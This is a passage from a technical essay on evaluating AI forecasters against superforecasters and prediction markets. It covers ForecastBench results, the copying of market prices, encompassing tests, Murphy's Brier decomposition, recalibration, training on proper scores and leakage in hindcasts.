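Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied with *Not So Fast* a week after the announcement. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are specific enough to check. The first is that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed at July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments have found that teams do better than individuals. A basic Good Judgment project has at least 16 forecasters per question, twice the ForecastBench average.

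This is a good reason to think superforecasters at their best would score higher, but it doesn't undermine the narrower finding that AI systems now do about as well as the median of eight people working separately.

Another objection is that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, look more like dataset questions than the new geopolitical risks that Good Judgment's clients ask about. This limits how far the result generalises, but it doesn't obviously favour either side, because the superforecasters faced the same mix of questions.

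Metaculus' FutureEval tournaments avoid the frozen baseline because professionals and bots answer the same new questions each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, on a scale where zero is a tie. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In its July reply, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals were ahead "by a large margin", which was true of the 2025 results but not of the two most recent seasons. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually over the summer.

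In 2025, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He withdrew that judgment in August, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026). At the time, a bot led the Metaculus Cup and bots held five of the top ten places.

It is therefore plausible that the AI systems match human forecasters on ForecastBench, and a separate live test with up-to-date human forecasters also suggests parity. Neither result shows whether the AI systems would do as well without other people's forecasts to start from.

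### What a copier would score

Bastani and colleagues had themselves found that GPT-4.5, then the best model on the market questions, was largely repeating the price in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and half of them were within 0.5 percentage points of the price. On 26 of 122 questions, it submitted the exact price. Good Judgment complained that the July announcement left out this finding.

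Cassi's system uses the price more selectively. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes an earlier version that makes its own forecast, compares it with the price, and has a language model review any large disagreement. This step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. Using the price this way is sensible for anyone who wants accurate forecasts, and the superforecasters did it too. One wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right."

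To find out who added something, one needs the score of a forecaster who adds nothing. Setting p equal to m in the formula for the adjusted score gives exactly zero. To turn this into a Brier Index, ForecastBench first adds back the market's average squared error, which was 0.0769 in August 2026:

(1 − √0.0769) × 100 = 72.3

That is the score for copying the price on the day forecasts are due. The price in the prompt is ten days older and therefore a little worse. Dominus compared the two on 3,175 settled questions and found Brier scores of 0.0767 for the newer price and 0.0843 for the older one. The extra 0.0076 lowers the copier's index to

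(1 − √0.0845) × 100 = 70.9

Dominus's figures put the main competitors on the same scale:

| Market questions, August 2026 | Adjusted Brier score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's entry of May 2026 | −0.022 | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.017 | 75.6 |
| Copy of the price on the due date | 0 | 72.3 |
| Copy of the price in the prompt | +0.008 | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the price | about +0.02 | 68.1 |
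| The same models, without the price | about +0.16 | 51.5 |

Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no higher than an entry that copied the market price from the prompt. The institute's own models scored about 16 points higher when the prompt included the price, but would have scored higher still by submitting that price unchanged. Without the price, they barely beat a constant forecast of 50%. These models had little or no ability to look things up, so their score without the price understates what a full AI forecaster can do alone. The comparison still shows how much of a good score on market questions can come from the prompt.

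Dominus also tested each of the 527 forecasters with at least 50 settled market questions and found 442 significantly worse than the market. None was significantly better after correction for the number of tests.

The adjusted score compares the 442 with the price on the due date, which was not in their prompts, so the post overstates the result a little when it describes them as worse than the price they were "handed". A system that exactly copied the older price in its prompt would be expected to score 0.0076 worse than the due-date price, and with enough questions it could end up among the 442. However, a system with live web access could have looked up the newer price.

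Two forecasters came close to beating the market. Cassi's margin was 0.022 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040, p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.035, p = 0.017). Both are significant when tested alone. Dominus argues that both should be tested without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument works for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's human reference, but it is weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it already led the same leaderboard, partly on the same questions. One survey respondent, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, had warned of this problem: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

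Dominus has no institutional reputation behind the work, but published the code and a list of nine limitations. One is that a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove the AI copied it, since a good independent forecaster will often agree with a good market. Another is that about half the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room to improve on the price.

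The post also explains why the published index can change even when the forecasts do not. In April, Good Judgment cited the superforecasters' lead on market questions as 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, though their forecasts and their margin over the market had not changed. The index fell because the constant that ForecastBench adds back had risen from about 0.056 to 0.077 as harder questions settled. Index values from different dates are therefore not comparable.

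### Why subtracting the market's score leaves the ranking unchanged

A natural way to reward original insight would be to rank forecasters by how much they beat the market. But if everyone answers the same questions, this produces the same ranking as the ordinary Brier score. A forecaster's average margin is

average of [(m − o)² − (p − o)²] = market's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score

and the market's score is the same number for everybody. Subtracting from it moves all the forecasters by the same amount and never changes their order. When they answer different questions, as the superforecasters and recent AI systems did, the subtraction can change the order, but only by correcting for who had the harder questions.

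*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), a preprint from a group that develops forecasting systems, compared the two rankings in 25 ForecastBench rounds and found them identical in each. In the July 2024 round, the market had a Brier score of 0.069 and beat all 130 model set-ups. GPT-4o with the price in its prompt ranked first by margin over the market because its score of 0.100 was the closest to the market's. Of the top 15 set-ups, 14 had seen the price.

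A forecaster can also score worse than the market and still have something to add to its price. Suppose the market scores 0.10 and two AI forecasters each score a slightly worse 0.11. One takes the market price and adds random errors, while the other works independently and makes different mistakes from the market's. They would tie in every ranking above, but only the second could improve the market's forecast.

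### Does the AI's forecast improve the fit?

Economists test for this with forecast encompassing. One forecast encompasses another if the second is of no further use to someone who already has the first. For yes-or-no events, the test fits a regression to settled questions:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price + c × log-odds of the AI's forecast

If c is zero, the price encompasses the AI's forecast. When c is positive, the AI knew something that the price didn't reflect.

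It is hard to estimate c for the forecasters that matter most here, which are AIs that nearly copy the market price. The regression's two inputs are then almost the same, so it can't determine how to divide the weight between them. Vaticinus Research split the questions in each round into random halves and ranked the models by c in each half. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score.

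A more stable approach is to measure how much the AI's forecast improves the whole fit. The analyst fits the regression with and without the forecast, and each time takes the logarithm of the probability the regression gives to what happened. The average increase from adding the forecast is the incremental log-likelihood, an improvement in the logarithmic score measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

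Suppose the market prices a large group of events at 60%, and 60% of them happen. An AI forecaster that correctly divides them into two equal groups with chances of 80% and 40% adds 0.086 nats. A forecaster that can only divide them into equal groups with chances of 62% and 58% adds about 0.001 nats.

Those two cases are close to what Vaticinus Research found. Across 370,972 forecasts between July 2024 and May 2026, language models added an average of 0.0012 nats to the market price, and newer models did no better than older ones. Superforecasters in July 2024 added 0.091 nats.

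Both figures are corrected for small samples. Adding any input to a regression, even random numbers, improves its fit to the data it was fitted on, by an average of 1/(2N) nats with N questions. That is 0.002 nats with 250 questions and 0.018 with 28, which is roughly how many each superforecaster answered. The correction removed about three-quarters of the models' apparent contribution but only a sixth of the superforecasters'.

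The result for models is based on a lot of data. The human figure is much less certain, as the group acknowledges in the preprint, because it comes from 23 people and 56 questions in a single round. On those 56 questions, the gap between humans and models was 0.087 nats, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.177. The 1/(2N) correction is an approximation for large samples, and the superforecasters answered too few questions for the group to check the correction on held-out data.

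The choice of market price also matters. Vaticinus Research reports a Brier score of 0.131 for the market on the superforecasters' questions, which gives the superforecasters an advantage of 0.044. Dominus uses the price on the due date and gets a market score of 0.100 on almost the same number of questions from that round, which reduces the advantage to 0.017. The results probably differ because Vaticinus Research used the older price. If so, part of the advantage it found came from ten days of news that the superforecasters could read and most of the language models could not.

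A newer comparison, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), gives Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket across 16 races, assuming the Democrat wins the undecided race in Alaska. But the published probabilities show that 0.012 of the 0.015 difference came from Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas. In all four, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than Polymarket did, and the Democrat won. Their higher probabilities could reflect real insight into each state or one correct guess about the national mood.

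### Combining an AI forecaster with the market

No other group has yet confirmed the near-zero figure for language models. Alur and colleagues had already reported a more favourable result for Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster in November 2025. In their harder test, they made forecasts at five dates for each of 322 questions. The AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.126 and the market had 0.111. The weighted average of forecast and price with the best Brier score gave the AI a weight of 0.33 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47) and scored 0.106, better than either alone.

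A weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one if their errors differ. Let A and M be the Brier scores of the AI and the market, and K the average product of their errors, (p − o)(m − o). An average with weight w on the AI scores

w²A + (1 − w)²M + 2w(1 − w)K

A small weight on the AI helps whenever K is less than M. If the AI simply copies the market price, K equals M. If it copies the price and adds random errors, K still equals M on average, so neither kind of copier can help. For the AIA Forecaster, the published weights imply that K was about 0.096, clearly below the market's 0.111. With w = 0.33, the three terms are 0.014, 0.050 and 0.042, which add up to the reported 0.106.

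On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.075 and the market scored 0.097 (lower is better). The best weighted average of the two put 0.87 of the weight on the AI, and Alur and colleagues concluded that the price added nothing to the AI's forecast. But this version of the system had the price in its prompt, so its forecast already contained much of the information in the price. Without the price, it scored 0.085, still better than the market.

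The two sets of results may differ because most of the models in the Vaticinus data used only their training data or a few news articles, whereas the AIA Forecaster runs repeated searches and combines many attempts. A model whose training data ends months before a question opens is unlikely to have information that traders lack. Vaticinus Research found a higher average, 0.004 nats, for systems entered by outside teams, many of which had search and other tools. That advantage almost disappears when the best round is excluded, and the group presents it only as a hypothesis.

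The AIA result comes from hindcasts, so leaked outcomes could have inflated it. A leaked outcome is information that the market price lacked, so leakage would look the same as a real contribution from the AI. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of search results contained leaked information. On ForecastBench questions, their most pessimistic treatment of the affected questions worsened the Brier score by only 0.0007, while adding the AI to the market improved it by 0.005. Leakage on that scale wouldn't explain the improvement, but they measured its effect on different questions from those that showed the improvement. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, a synthesis of Metaculus research, rates the AIA report as the most careful of the studies claiming parity with superforecasters but still doesn't accept hindcasts as proof.

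Alur and colleagues also ran a small live test in August 2025, in which leakage was impossible and the system had no access to market prices. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 with search and the market scored 0.111, a difference too small to mean much with so few questions. Without search, the system scored 0.361, far worse than always forecasting 50%.

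## Splitting the score into calibration and the ability to tell cases apart

A forecaster can get a poor Brier score by failing to tell likely events from unlikely ones, or by telling them apart quite well but giving them the wrong probabilities. The second fault is much easier to fix. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into separate measures of the two faults.

### Murphy's decomposition

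Suppose a test covers 100 possible events and 20 of them happen. Anna says 20% every time. Ben says 10% for 80 of the events, of which 8 happen, and 60% for the other 20, of which 12 happen. Carla sorts the events into the same two groups as Ben, but says 0% where he says 10% and 90% where he says 60%.

Start with a group of questions to which a forecaster gave the same probability f. If a share h of these events happen, the group's average squared error is

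h(1 − f)² + (1 − h)f²
= (f − h)² + h(1 − h)

This is the same algebra that showed why honest forecasts get the best expected Brier score, with the observed frequency in place of the forecaster's belief. The term (f − h)² is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. The term h(1 − h) remains even if the forecaster states the group's frequency exactly, and it is close to zero when nearly all or nearly none of the group's events happen.

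The last step uses the law of total variance, as Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, explains. The variance of all the outcomes equals the average variance within the groups plus the variance between the groups' frequencies. With b for the overall frequency, and averaging over all questions,

average of h(1 − h) = b(1 − b) − average of (h − b)²

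Putting the pieces together gives

Brier score = average of (f − h)² − average of (h − b)² + b(1 − b)
= reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures miscalibration, so a low value is good, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' frequencies are from the overall frequency, and a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on the questions.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
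|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (always 20%) | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Ben (10% or 60%) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Carla (0% or 90%) | 0.026 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.146 |

Ben's resolution is 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.2)² + 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.04. Carla has the same resolution, but her overconfidence adds a reliability penalty of 0.8 × (0 − 0.1)² + 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.026, which cancels about two-thirds of it. The skill score relative to Anna's base rate is resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty, which gives 0.25 for Ben and 0.09 for Carla.

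### Why calibration alone cannot show skill

Anna is perfectly calibrated but has no skill, like the forecaster who gave every cardinal 1%. In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) found that the resolution of British temperature forecasts for one to five days ahead generally fell as lead time grew. Reliability showed no clear trend, so someone who checked only calibration would have missed the decline.

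AI forecasters provide a similar case. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested language models on Kalshi questions, mostly about sport. Every model was better calibrated than the market, but the leading models had Brier scores similar to the market's. The uncertainty term is the same for everyone who answers the same questions, so the market probably made up for its poorer calibration with higher resolution.

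*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of measuring a model's confidence in its answers to questions that don't involve forecasting events. The calibration errors ranged from 0.036 to 0.043 and were statistically indistinguishable, but confidence based on the model's behaviour had more than twice the resolution of the confidence it stated in words. However, the two measurements covered partly different questions.

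High resolution doesn't prove insight into individual cases either. In the earlier example of two classes with base rates of 10% and 90%, a forecaster who simply gives each case the base rate of its class has a resolution of 0.16.

### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the share of events that happened against the probability the forecaster stated. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Carla's diagram has one point above the diagonal, because 10% of the events she gave a 0% chance happened, and one below it, because only 60% of the events she gave a 90% chance happened. A curve flatter than the diagonal, like hers, means the probabilities are too extreme, and a steeper curve means they are too cautious.

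The whole curve can also lie above or below the diagonal, which means the probabilities are too low or too high overall. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of error as over-extremity and over-prediction. Many AI papers use "underconfident" both for probabilities too close to 50% and for probabilities that are too low.

Nel's results for Claude Opus 4.5 on 300 Kalshi questions supply the numbers for a real diagram:

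| Average stated probability | Questions | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 19% |
| 15% | 32 | 19% |
| 25% | 42 | 33% |
| 36% | 31 | 35% |
| 44% | 36 | 33% |
| 57% | 34 | 35% |
| 64% | 29 | 72% |
| 75% | 24 | 54% |
| 85% | 16 | 69% |
| 95% | 20 | 70% |

The calibration curve is too flat. Murphy's formula splits Claude's Brier score of 0.227 into a reliability of 0.020, a resolution of 0.034 and an uncertainty of 0.241. Claude's skill against the overall base rate was only 0.06, but it would have been about 0.14 with the same resolution and perfect calibration.

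AI researchers usually report a related number, the expected calibration error. It is the average absolute gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of questions in each row. Claude's is 0.12 and Carla's is 0.14.

### Why bins mislead, and two remedies

Claude gave many different probabilities, so Nel had to group them into bins, and the choice of bins affects the result. Errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose a forecaster says 1% on half the questions in a bin and 9% on the other half, but the true frequencies are 9% for the first half and 1% for the second. The average forecast and the average frequency are both 5%, so the bin looks perfectly calibrated.

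Chance also makes calibration look worse than it is. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives probability f to the n questions in a bin, the expected squared gap between forecast and frequency is f(1 − f)/n. With ten bins centred on 5%, 15% and so on, this adds about 1.7/N to the reliability term in a test of N questions, or 0.017 with 100 questions and 0.002 with 1,000. In Nel's test, chance would account for about 0.006 of Claude's reliability term of 0.020. Chance inflates resolution by nearly the same amount, so the 0.14 above is somewhat too high.

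In 2007, Bröcker and Smith proposed consistency bars as a remedy. The evaluator treats the stated probabilities as correct, simulates the outcomes many times, and marks the range in which each bin's frequency usually falls. For the 42 questions to which Claude gave about 25%, the frequency would fall between roughly 12% and 38% in 95% of simulations, so the observed 33% is within the expected range. For the 20 questions near 95%, the range is about 85% to 100%, and the observed 70% is far below it. These ranges assume independent outcomes and would be wider if the questions depended on the same events.

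In 2021, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan replaced the bins with isotonic regression. The method sorts the forecasts by stated probability and starts with each distinct probability as its own group. Whenever the event occurred more often in one group than in the next higher group, the method merges the two, until the frequencies never fall as the stated probability rises. It assumes only that a higher forecast should not mean a less likely event.

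The same merging rule reduces Claude's ten rows to seven levels, which cluster around 19%, 34% and 66%, so Claude separated the questions into about three kinds in this test. About a third of the events happened whether Claude said 25% or 57%.

### Sharpness and the ROC curve

Sharpness is how widely a forecaster's probabilities spread, regardless of the outcomes. Measured as a variance, it is 0 for Anna, 0.04 for Ben and 0.13 for Carla. For a calibrated forecaster such as Ben, sharpness equals resolution. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the forecaster's goal as being as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

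Sharp forecasts that aren't calibrated show only that the forecaster is confident. Hebling Vieira shows that the variance of a perfect forecaster's probabilities must equal the variance of the outcomes, which is 0.16 here. The variance of Carla's probabilities is closer to 0.16 than Ben's, but her score is worse, because imperfect forecasters who match the variance of the outcomes are overconfident.

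The ROC curve ("receiver operating characteristic") measures only how well a forecaster ranks events. The evaluator picks a threshold, treats every probability above it as a warning, and plots the share of events caught against the share of non-events with a false alarm. Repeating this for every threshold traces the curve. If the threshold is between Ben's two probabilities, he catches 12 of 20 events (60%) and raises false alarms for 8 of 80 non-events (10%). Peirce's score for Finley was the difference between these two rates for Finley's forecasts.

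*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains the area under the curve as a bet. You draw at random one event that happened and one that didn't, and bet that the forecaster gave the first a higher probability. The area is your chance of winning, with a tie counted as half a win. It is 0.5 for Anna. Ben and Carla both get 0.75, because only the order of the probabilities matters.

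### How well calibrated AI forecasters are

Studies disagree about whether AI forecasters are too extreme or too cautious at short lead times, and both errors seem to be real. Alur and colleagues found probabilities too close to 50%, whereas Claude in Nel's test was too extreme. (Nel's figures for the other four models are unreliable, for the reason given earlier.)

Changing only the prompt can turn forecasts that are too high into forecasts that are too low. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), models were typically overconfident about events they considered likely. GPT-4.1 was well calibrated up to about 70%, but events it rated as more likely than that happened much less often than it predicted. With a prompt that asked for a narrative, however, two Claude Sonnet models gave a probability of about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time.

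Calibration can also depend on the kind of question. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a source of economic data. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), football forecasts made 24 hours before the match showed no consistent bias. But the researchers averaged the probabilities of seven model versions before drawing the calibration diagram, so opposite errors in individual models could have cancelled out.

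The largest errors come from questions unlike those on forecasting platforms. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models published experimental results and asked for the probability that a related biological hypothesis was true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with ROC areas of 0.75 and 0.74. Their Brier scores were 0.277 and 0.288, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%, mainly because their probabilities were too low.

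The design of the test probably contributed to this. Half the hypotheses were chosen to be true, and a biologist who is used to finding that most proposed effects are absent might also have started below 50%. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made their rankings worse.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports an even larger error. A model estimated the probability that it would settle each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only 9 (10%). The ROC area was a respectable 0.71, but the published frequencies imply a reliability of 0.267 and a resolution of only 0.010. Even with perfect calibration, the model would therefore have improved by only 0.010 on the Brier score of 0.093 from always forecasting the base rate, and with nine successes, much of that improvement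 could be luck.

### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

The usual correction, Platt scaling, is the log-odds adjustment described earlier with a shift added:

corrected log-odds = a × stated log-odds + b

The slope a is the multiplying constant, and the shift b moves every probability up or down. If a is positive, the order of the forecasts stays the same, so the correction can repair calibration but cannot improve the ability to tell cases apart.

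Alur and colleagues used a fixed slope of √3 (about 1.73) and no shift, which improved their Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Most of the gain came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%, which the adjustment could move the most. When they instead estimated the slope from an older set of questions, the score improved only to 0.1104. Isotonic regression fitted to the same older questions barely improved it, to 0.1134. Isotonic regression is more flexible than Platt scaling, so it can more easily fit chance patterns in the old data.

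A correction that improves one system's forecasts can make another's worse. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied Platt scaling to a GPT-5.1 forecaster with search. This made its Brier score 1.7% worse on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026.

For example, this can happen with the 100 questions above. Suppose Dana sorts them as Ben does but says 15% and 40%, for a Brier score of 0.130. She is too cautious, but correcting for this with a slope of √3 turns her 40% into 33%, further from the true frequency of 60%, and worsens her score to 0.137. She needs a slope of about 2 and an upward shift of about 1.2, and finding these values requires past outcomes.

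Platt scaling can also make related forecasts contradict each other. If exactly one of three outcomes must happen and a forecaster gives each 33%, a slope of √3 reduces each to 23%, so they total only 69%. In Yuan and colleagues' test, scaling increased violations of this kind by 28%. They did better by training a small language model to reconcile the forecasts for related questions, which improved the Brier score by 9.3% and removed most of the contradictions. Without the original forecaster's written reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%, so much of the gain came from evidence that adjusting the probabilities alone could not use.

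When past outcomes from the same field are available, the gains can be large. Platt scaling improved Claude Opus 5's score on the biology questions from 0.277 to 0.200. Its reliability term fell from 0.079 to 0.002, while its resolution rose only from 0.050 to 0.051. Igoe and colleagues also trained a model on two fields of biology and tested it on a third. Depending on the field tested, the model kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in reliability that full training gave, but essentially none of the improvement in resolution. It had learned how confident to be in general, but not how to tell true hypotheses from false ones in an unfamiliar field.

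### Training a model on the score

Developers can also improve calibration by using a proper score as the reward in training. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) did this with five strictly proper scores, starting from the same open model, GPT-OSS-120B. The model answered each of 7,076 training questions eight times. Training made the attempts that scored above the average of the eight more likely and the others less likely. The test used 965 other news questions with lead times of 7 to 90 days.

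The five scores differ in how strongly they penalise particular errors. The logarithmic score penalises wrong forecasts made with near certainty far more than the Brier score does, while Beta(8,8) is sensitive mainly to differences near 50%.

To see what each model had learned, Turtel and colleagues split the gains into bias, information and noise. Bias is a systematic tendency to go too high or too low. Information is variation in the forecasts that follows the outcomes, and noise is variation that doesn't. Murphy's terms do not isolate noise, since random errors damage both calibration and resolution. The distinction is useful because averaging repeated forecasts reduces noise but leaves bias alone. The table shows each part's estimated contribution as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score:

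| Training score | Brier score | Expected calibration error | ROC area | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | – | – | – |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |

Reduced bias accounts for more than half of the gain from training on the logarithmic and Brier scores. The two resulting models have almost the same Brier score, but the Brier-trained model gained more information and the log-trained model became less noisy. Training on the Beta(8,8) score left the calibration error almost unchanged, perhaps because only 28.5% of the test events happened and this score barely distinguishes between low probabilities.

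Small differences in the table may be due to luck in training. When Turtel and colleagues trained the logarithmic and Brier versions three times each, the average ROC areas were identical and the log-trained models had a slightly better Brier score. The two versions still differed in information and noise. But separating information from noise depends on a statistical model of how forecasts arise, and the experiment covers only one language model and one set of questions.

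*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025), the World Meteorological Organization's account of a workshop with more than 200 experts, raises a similar concern about AI weather models. Meteorologists traditionally calculated scores after a model had made its forecasts, but many AI developers now train models on those scores. Some scores lead to forecasts that are too smooth, and others to forecasts of too much rain.

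Scoring by squared error can reward smoothed forecasts. Suppose 20 mm of rain will fall on one of two towns, with even odds. Forecasting 10 mm for both gives a squared error of 100 per town. Forecasting 20 mm for one town and none for the other gives an error per town of 0 if right and 400 if wrong, for an average of 200. The forecast with the best average score is therefore 10 mm in both towns, even though that will not happen.

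A probability forecaster doesn't face this problem in the same form, because it can state 50% for each town. Gneiting and colleagues argue that the choice of training score matters much less for probability forecasts, since the same forecast is ideal under every strictly proper score. The results from Turtel and colleagues qualify this, because models with limited training do not reach that ideal, and the choice of score affects which errors remain.

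Rewarding only correct answers is riskier than using any of these proper scores, because it penalizes a confident error no more than a cautious one. Sarfati and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained with a method that usually rewards answers this way, and found it overconfident. Small classifiers applied to the model's internal activations gave much better calibrated estimates of whether its answers were right, so the activations contained information that the model's stated confidence left out.

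### Whether to recalibrate before comparing

Ben and Carla know the same amount, but Ben's Brier score is much better. Whether that is fair depends on the purpose of the comparison.

Gneiting and colleagues faced this problem with weather models that predict a single value, such as tomorrow's temperature. Developers often train AI weather models to minimise squared error, so a comparison on squared error may favour these models over physics-based ones. Forecasting centres also normally correct the output of physics-based models before publishing it, and a comparison of raw output leaves out that correction.

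They solve this by applying the same extension of isotonic regression to every model, which converts each single-value forecast into a calibrated probability distribution. They then score the distributions with the continuous ranked probability score, which is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. Only the order of a model's original values matters, so no model gains or loses from the scale it uses. In this comparison, Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading European physics-based model on pressure, temperature and wind when both started from the same data.

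The result measures potential performance because the correction uses the outcomes of the test itself. Gneiting and colleagues designed the method for single-valued forecasts, and they consider it better in principle to announce a score in advance when that is fair to everyone. Probability forecasters know their target from the start, so there is less reason to excuse Carla.

There is still a good case for treating AI systems and people equally when they compete. Averaging forecasts can worsen calibration. If several people have different evidence for an event and each says 70%, their combined evidence may justify 85%, but the average is still 70%. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues found that recalibrating blended weather forecasts improved them, even though the forecasts in the blend were already calibrated.

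This correction affects the comparison with superforecasters. The AIA Forecaster scored 0.1140 before correction, slightly worse than the superforecaster median's 0.1110, and 0.1076 after correction, slightly better. Alur and colleagues therefore tried the same correction on the superforecasters and found a best slope of 1.72, almost the same as the 1.73 used for the AI. The AI stayed ahead, though the uncorrected scores were already too close to be statistically distinguishable. A leaderboard that compares corrected AI forecasts with an uncorrected human median gives the AI an advantage that doesn't come from knowing more about the events.

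However, recalibrating first hides the error that matters to someone who acts on the published probability. Suppose an event would cause a $100 loss and protection against it costs $5, so protection is worth buying whenever the probability exceeds 5%. On the 80 questions where Ben says 10%, his client buys protection every time and spends $400. Carla says 0% on those questions, so her client buys none and loses $800 when 8 of the events happen. Recalibration would make the two forecasters look identical.

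Evaluators can serve both purposes by publishing the raw score alongside a recalibrated one, with the correction estimated from earlier questions instead of the test questions. Users could then apply the same correction themselves. The correction would be much harder to justify for five-year forecasts, because a new AI forecaster has no settled five-year questions to estimate it from.

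## Testing on past events and measuring leakage

Hindcasts help make up for a shortage of settled questions. Climate forecasters have relied on them for decades because they would otherwise have very little to score. Mason notes in *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts* that most seasonal forecasts began in the 1990s or later and rarely come out more than once a month. These forecasts depend on El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and only a few major El Niño events have occurred in that time.

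### Artificial skill in climate hindcasts

*Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading* (Risbey, Squire and colleagues, 2021) calls skill in hindcasts "artificial skill" if no real forecaster could have achieved it, for example because the method used data from after the forecast date.

Choosing predictors from many candidates can create artificial skill. A statistician who wants to forecast a region's rainfall can try sea temperatures, pressures and winds from dozens of places. If 50 independent candidates have no real connection to the rainfall, two or three will pass a 5% significance test by chance on average, and the probability that at least one passes is 92%. An equation built on them will fit past rainfall but fail to predict future rainfall. Developers of AI forecasters run the same risk when they try many prompts on the same old questions. If the Brier scores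 of 30 equally good prompts vary by luck with a standard deviation of 0.005, the best prompt will look about 0.01 better than the average one.

Leakage can also come from correcting a model's bias. During a forecast, a climate model drifts towards its own average climate, which may be warmer or colder than the real one. Forecasters therefore subtract the model's average forecast for that month and lead time, and treat the remainder as the departure from normal. The result depends on which years go into the average. Risbey and colleagues tested nine models on the years from 1999 to 2016. Their "fair" correction used the average from 1982 to 1998, and their "unfair" correction used the average from the test period itself, which nobody could have known when the forecasts began.

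At a lead time of six months, the unfair correction did better for eight of the nine models. For four of them, it was closer to the observed temperature in about 80% of comparisons. The models' biases had changed between the two periods, so the older average no longer removed them. After the fair correction, one model's forecasts were still about 1°C too warm on average, when a warming of 0.5°C is enough to count as an El Niño. The unfair correction also helped more at longer lead times, because the change in bias was larger there. Hindcasts of this kind therefore exaggerate skill most at long lead times, where real skill is hardest to find.

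Risbey and colleagues found that the unfair correction can distort comparisons between models, although some climate scientists defend it on the grounds that it treats all models alike. Two models that were among the best with the unfair correction were among the worst with the fair one. With the fair correction, the models were generally no better than a simple regression on the current temperature.

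The usual safeguard is cross-validation, which leaves out the year to be forecast and rebuilds the method from the other years. In its guidelines, the World Meteorological Organization calls this best practice for bias correction. In the El Niño test it made almost no difference, even when Risbey and colleagues left out seven years around each forecast, because the remaining years still came from the test period. Mason says that for statistical methods, the forecaster must also choose the predictors again at every step. Mason also cites advice to leave out 40% to 60% of the data, which is hardly feasible with short climate records.

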